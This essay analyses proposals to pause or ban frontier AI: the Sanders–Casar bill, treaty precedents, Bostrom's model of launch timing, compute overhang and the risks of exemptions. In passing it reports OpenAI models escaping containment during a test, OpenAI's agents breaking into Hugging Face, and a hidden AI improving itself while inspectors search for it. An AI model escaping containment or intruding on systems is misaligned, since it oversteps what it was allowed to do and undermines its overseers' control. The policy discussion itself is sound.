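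*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* (2026) argues against a permanent pause on the grounds that it would probably collapse within years or decades, perhaps when relations between the countries are worse. A longer pause also gives a secret project more time to succeed. But Plan A pauses too late for anyone who wants to stop short of AGI, because it allows AI to reach the level of top human experts, which is AGI by most definitions. Its five-year pause is also more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example, so it would need cheaper monitoring, slower growth in compute or some other condition more favorable than those Gan assumes. Even good monitoring may not be enough, because in several of the failures that Plan A describes, the monitoring raises an alarm and the people in charge explain it away.

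On 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

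*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would ban much more than its name suggests. It defines superintelligence to include AI that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. A court might decide that GPT-6 Astra already qualifies. The definition also covers systems that somebody could easily modify to reach that level, which could include a model that lacks only a better harness. To address foreign competition, the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls. Until other countries agreed, only the United States, which leads in AI, would pause.

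Trump is unlikely to sign a bill limiting AI. In December 2025 he signed an order to limit state AI laws in the name of national and economic security, according to Gizmodo. In September 2026 he vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which makes hearings and negotiations more likely, but Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

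Trump's administration has been more willing to talk to China than to restrain American companies. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). China has therefore publicly accepted talks about AI, but neither the dialogue nor the incident channel commits either country to slow down. They could still be useful practice, because an agreement to pause would depend on officials being able to quickly ask each other about a suspicious event.

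### What earlier agreements depended on

Rival countries have restrained dangerous technologies through agreements before. Those agreements differed in how easily others could detect a violation and how much a violator could gain.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and nearly every country takes part. Manufacturers could switch to substitutes, so cheating gained them little except lower costs. Cheating could also be detected by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. A secret training run leaves no comparable trace that other countries can measure from abroad.

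Bans on human cloning have lasted with almost no verification. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, though many countries have their own laws. A small laboratory could attempt cloning in secret, yet nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person, most likely because cloning is risky, widely condemned and not very useful to a government or a company. A similar norm against using gene-edited human embryos for pregnancy held until 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had broken it. A court sent him to prison, but the babies had already been born. Frontier AI offers profits and military advantages that cloning never did, so disapproval alone would probably restrain it much less.

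Nuclear arms control is a closer comparison because the parties were military rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles and launchers, which are large enough to count, and later treaties added on-site inspections. Each side had thousands of warheads, so hiding a few more would not have stopped the other from retaliating. A 1989 American assessment of the START treaty, cited by Gan, separated three tasks that an agreement on AI would also require: collecting information, judging whether cheating would matter strategically, and having a response ready in time.

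The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a less encouraging precedent. It has no inspection system, and the laboratories and equipment used to make biological weapons also have peaceful uses. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years.

| Agreement | What others could check | What a cheat could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty | Chemicals in the air | Lower costs |
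| Bans on human cloning | Very little | Little profit or power |
| Nuclear arms treaties | Missiles and launchers | Little, while both sides could retaliate |
| Biological weapons treaty | Very little | A weapon that others had given up |
| Pause on frontier AI | Large clusters, but few small experiments | Possibly a decisive lead |

A pause on AI would resemble nuclear arms control as long as frontier training needs 100,000 chips in one place. As better methods let developers use fewer chips, it would come to resemble the biological weapons treaty. Unlike the gain from hiding a missile, the gain from hiding an AI system could also grow, because the system might be able to improve itself while inspectors were still looking for it.

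## What would stopping cost, and could it make matters worse?

A limit that governments could enforce might still be a mistake. It would delay whatever good more powerful AI could do, and a badly designed limit could increase the danger. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) gives the most detailed account of what would be lost by delay. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the risks of AI to a wide audience, so many readers were surprised that he argued for speed.

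### Counting the cost in lives

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He therefore compares building it to surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who might die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. He objects when people compare it to Russian roulette instead.

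His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they would have about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

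which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33%.

Few people propose never building it, so the more useful model asks how long to wait. The chance of catastrophe starts at p and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate r. Meanwhile people die at a rate m₀ of 2.5% a year, which falls to m₁, 0.07%, after a successful launch. The wait that gives people alive today the most years of life is

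t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. It produces these waits:

| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Risk at launch after any wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
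| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

In Bostrom's model, a short wait is enough when safety research is fast, but when it is very slow, waiting achieves so little that the best choice is to launch immediately, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone. In his refinements of the model, giving less weight to distant years usually lengthens the wait, as does an aversion to gambling with one's life, while a better quality of life after the launch shortens it.

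He also expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, because researchers could then study the real system and use it to help them. He therefore favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His plan is nearly the opposite of stopping short of AGI, and it requires a company to hold a finished AGI securely while studying it. In July 2026, OpenAI couldn't contain much weaker models during a test.

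### How much depends on the assumptions

Bostrom's death rate exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Among 8 billion people, 2.5% a year would mean 200 million deaths, more than three times the actual number. The model has the right average remaining lifespan but spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are young enough to live through a delay of a few years.

Even with his rate, if the risk of catastrophe is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by about two percentage points. With the actual death rate, half a point is enough. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a 12-month pause that begins once AI can fully automate software engineering and moves research compute to safety. In the model, the pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. The starting figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and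 nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. But even if the real effect were only a tenth as large, the pause would easily pass Bostrom's test. Someone who accepts Bostrom's values can therefore support a pause if researchers can use the time well.

The values themselves are more controversial. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) instead asks what gives humanity the best chance of surviving. The only downside of waiting is then the background risk that some other disaster destroys humanity. If, for illustration, that risk were 0.1% a year and the risk from AI were 20%, a year's delay would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk from AI by only 0.08 percentage points. Binder was still surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent. He also warns that selfish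 actors would accept higher risks, so better safety techniques might lead them to launch earlier without making anyone safer.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to leaving out future generations and to measuring people's interests by their well-being rather than by what they want. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. That is a guess, and his argument about consent is stronger. A heart patient chooses whether to have surgery, while a company that launches superintelligence chooses for everyone. Häggström accepts that unanimous consent is too much to ask, and suggests requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

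Bostrom answered similar criticisms in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he would not endorse this moral view as the whole truth, but that it could be part of a more complex one. He also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. In his introduction to the forum edition, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that his planned analysis of what is best for humanity's long-term survival might never get done.

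Others on the Effective Altruism Forum share his conclusion but argue for it differently. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that even though AI might cause extinction, it can be judged with the same tools people use for housing or medical policy. But ordinary policy analysis also counts the lives of people alive today, which an AI catastrophe would end.

### What people could still gain during a stop

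People could keep using existing models under a limit on new ones. The economist Michael Webb guessed that models of GPT-4's size could support decades of growth, and today's models are far stronger. Nobody has a good measure of how much of their value remains unused, but there are signs that it is a lot. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings, with no new training. AI is also finding software flaws faster than many organisations can install the fixes.

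IFP acknowledges that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new cures. It suggests moving resources from risky automated research into applications of existing AI, which would bring people some benefits sooner and others later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that his group is "not exactly de-growthers" and that people have to avoid the risks to enjoy the growth.

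Gan estimates what customers would lose under a stricter plan, in which a company spends 7.5 months using all its computing power for safety research, then develops AI along its original path. Customers would lose about half the value of the company's AI services over two years but only 4% over five. The five-year loss is small because computing power keeps growing, so most of the value comes after full service resumes. In this example, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. The estimate doesn't answer Bostrom's main concern about people who die during the delay, since they can't make up for their loss later as customers can.

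Better medicine would further weaken the case against stopping. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident of a 90% fall in age-related decline within five years, waiting perhaps 50 years for much safer AI could make sense. One reader criticized him for leaving the chance of such a breakthrough out of his main model. In a reply to another reader, Bostrom said that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. The narrower tools that Aguirre recommends would therefore soften the loss from stopping and, if they extended lives, make a longer stop easier to justify. Bostrom doubts that this would happen quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world.

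### The jump when a freeze ends

A compute overhang is computing power that developers could use for training as soon as a limit ends. Suppose the computing power available for training grows 2.5-fold a year. After a three-year freeze, developers would have

2.5³ ≈ 16

times as much as when it began. That is somewhat less than the 25-fold increase from GPT-4 to the largest training runs of 2025, but people would not have had years of intermediate models to learn from. If researchers also kept improving their methods by a factor of 3 each year, the freeze would end with the equivalent of more than 400 times as much computing power.

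It is uncertain whether developers would use it all at once. In the discussion of *Against argument from overhang risk*, one participant argues that a shortage of chips makes a sharp jump unlikely. Another replies that if each new generation of chips were four times as good, the same money would buy 64 times as much after three generations. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for technologies that had jumped ahead in this way after a pause and found none. This is mildly reassuring, but few technologies have been banned from use while a key component kept improving.

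A jump might not be harmful. Gan finds that an early 12-month pause lowers the risk by about five percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because developers have more computing power afterwards and so spend less time at the most dangerous levels. A pause that starts more than about 13 months into his 18-month scenario increases the risk, because a dangerous model already exists by then. But he assumes that an advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If people need time to notice problems with one model before the next arrives, faster progress after a pause could cancel the benefit.

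AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* raises the question of whether a limit would end suddenly or gradually, which makes a big difference. If a regulator let the permitted size of a training run grow fourfold a year while available computing power kept growing 2.5-fold, developers would need nearly six years to use up the 16-fold backlog. Gan's model suggests another way to avoid a jump. If computing power quadruples during a one-year pause, a company that used half of its computing power for AI research before the pause can follow its original path with only an eighth afterward. A regulator could limit the company's AI research to that share and leave the rest for safety research and customers.

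The type of limit also determines how much computing power accumulates:

| Limit | Computing power for training | When the limit ends |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap on training, with chips still on sale | Keeps growing | A large jump is possible |
| Pause with all chips serving customers | Keeps growing, and sales help pay for it | Owners can move chips back to training |
| Cap that rises on a schedule | Keeps growing | Developers use the backlog over several years |
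| Halt to production of AI chips | Stays roughly level | Little backlog |
| Hardwired pause | Falls as owners retire old chips | Factories first have to make new training chips |
| Restriction on release only | Keeps growing, and companies use it | The public may suddenly get much stronger models |

The temporary pause that Lifland and colleagues propose is the second of these, so it is easy to start but hard to end safely without a further rule. The hardwired pause does much better, though it doesn't stop people inventing better algorithms. If a freeze lasts long enough, superintelligence could end up running on consumer hardware, and Bostrom thinks it would then be ungovernable.

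### Who would hold the exemptions

Under a limit on AI, someone has to issue licences, send inspectors and decide who is exempt. Bostrom worries that an exemption for national security would move AI work into the military, where the public sees less of it and leaders might use it to seize power. An agreement that also bound armed forces would reduce this danger, but enforcing it everywhere could create a system of control that pushes societies towards totalitarianism.

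How much surveillance a limit needs depends on what it covers and how long it lasts. A registry of large clusters mostly affects businesses and can leave private computers alone. Limits on research are more intrusive because enforcing them involves interviews and computer searches. As dangerous training needs fewer chips, a government that insists on catching every violation will eventually want to monitor ordinary people. A two-year limit is therefore much less of a threat to privacy than a 20-year one. Privacy-preserving inspection could help, but only if the officials in charge can't secretly change what the inspectors look for.

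A freeze also protects whoever is ahead when it begins. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, companies could keep selling models already trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, but no newcomer could train one. The leading companies would keep their best products and no longer face the threat of a stronger rival. They also have the lawyers and technical staff to influence complicated rules and comply with them. Exempting small companies would save them paperwork but would not let them catch up. Governments could tax the extra profits or require the leaders to sell access on equal terms.

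Carlsmith worries most about international limits that allow some development to continue. A body that can approve the next system may end up choosing the only people allowed to build it. A complete halt avoids that choice but has no built-in way to end.

Bostrom describes how a halt could become permanent without anyone intending it. People who are neither very old nor very ill may always prefer to wait a few more years. If such people make the decision each time, they will keep postponing the launch. A treaty could guard against this by expiring unless its members renewed it, but a sudden expiry would release the whole overhang at once. A cap that rises automatically unless members vote to hold it down would handle both problems better, but it would weaken the guarantee that nobody builds a dangerous system.

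Bostrom worries least about a pause in which a leading company uses up some of its own lead. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. It also provides the least extra time, because the lead is only a few months.

Not limiting AI could also concentrate power. One of Bostrom's critics on the forum fears that a few powerful people will build AI that obeys only them and use it to dominate everyone else permanently. The critic thinks this could be worse than death, and Bostrom's comparison of years lived doesn't account for it. A government that restricts AI can misuse its inspectors, but courts and voters have some experience restraining governments and none restraining someone who controls a superintelligence.

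### If AGI is far off or the wrong concern

All of this assumes that developers could soon build AI well beyond today's. Yann LeCun has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, because they learn mostly from text and lack a good understanding of the physical world. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates models solving open mathematical problems and OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra. Its question was also about scaling, whereas much of the recent progress came from training models to reason and from better harnesses. LeCun's objection about the physical world has held up better, as his example of driving shows.

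If LeCun is right, the harm a limit does depends on its form. A capability threshold would do little harm, because models would never reach it and companies could continue working. A cap on training compute would do more, since it would block larger models that were useful and harmless. It might also miss the real danger if human-level AI eventually came from a different method that needed less computing power. Bostrom warns that if governments imposed a burdensome pause that later looked pointless, they would probably be less willing to act when it mattered.

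Uncertainty about AGI is still a poor reason to ignore it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that something hard to imagine isn't necessarily improbable. People had trouble imagining viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real risk.

The AI Now Institute argues more broadly that talk of AGI makes the industry's plans seem inevitable, attracts investment, and gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm AI already does. For example, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt has played down the harm data centres do to the climate by suggesting that AI has a better chance of solving climate change than people do. The institute thinks warnings about extinction have a similar effect, because they make flawed products look all-powerful and encourage an arms race with China. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026)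 adds that if the arguments for existential risk fail, present harms from AI, along with problems such as poverty and climate change, deserve more of people's attention.

The institute is right that companies profit from sounding close to AGI, but a danger they exaggerate can still be real. Several recent harms, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, don't depend on AGI. Someone who mainly cares about present harms therefore has good reasons to support independent audits, limits on dangerous abilities, and liability for developers. These measures would also be useful if AGI were near. A treaty that froze training for decades is much harder to justify because of present harms, since it would leave every existing model in use and do little about the harm those models cause.
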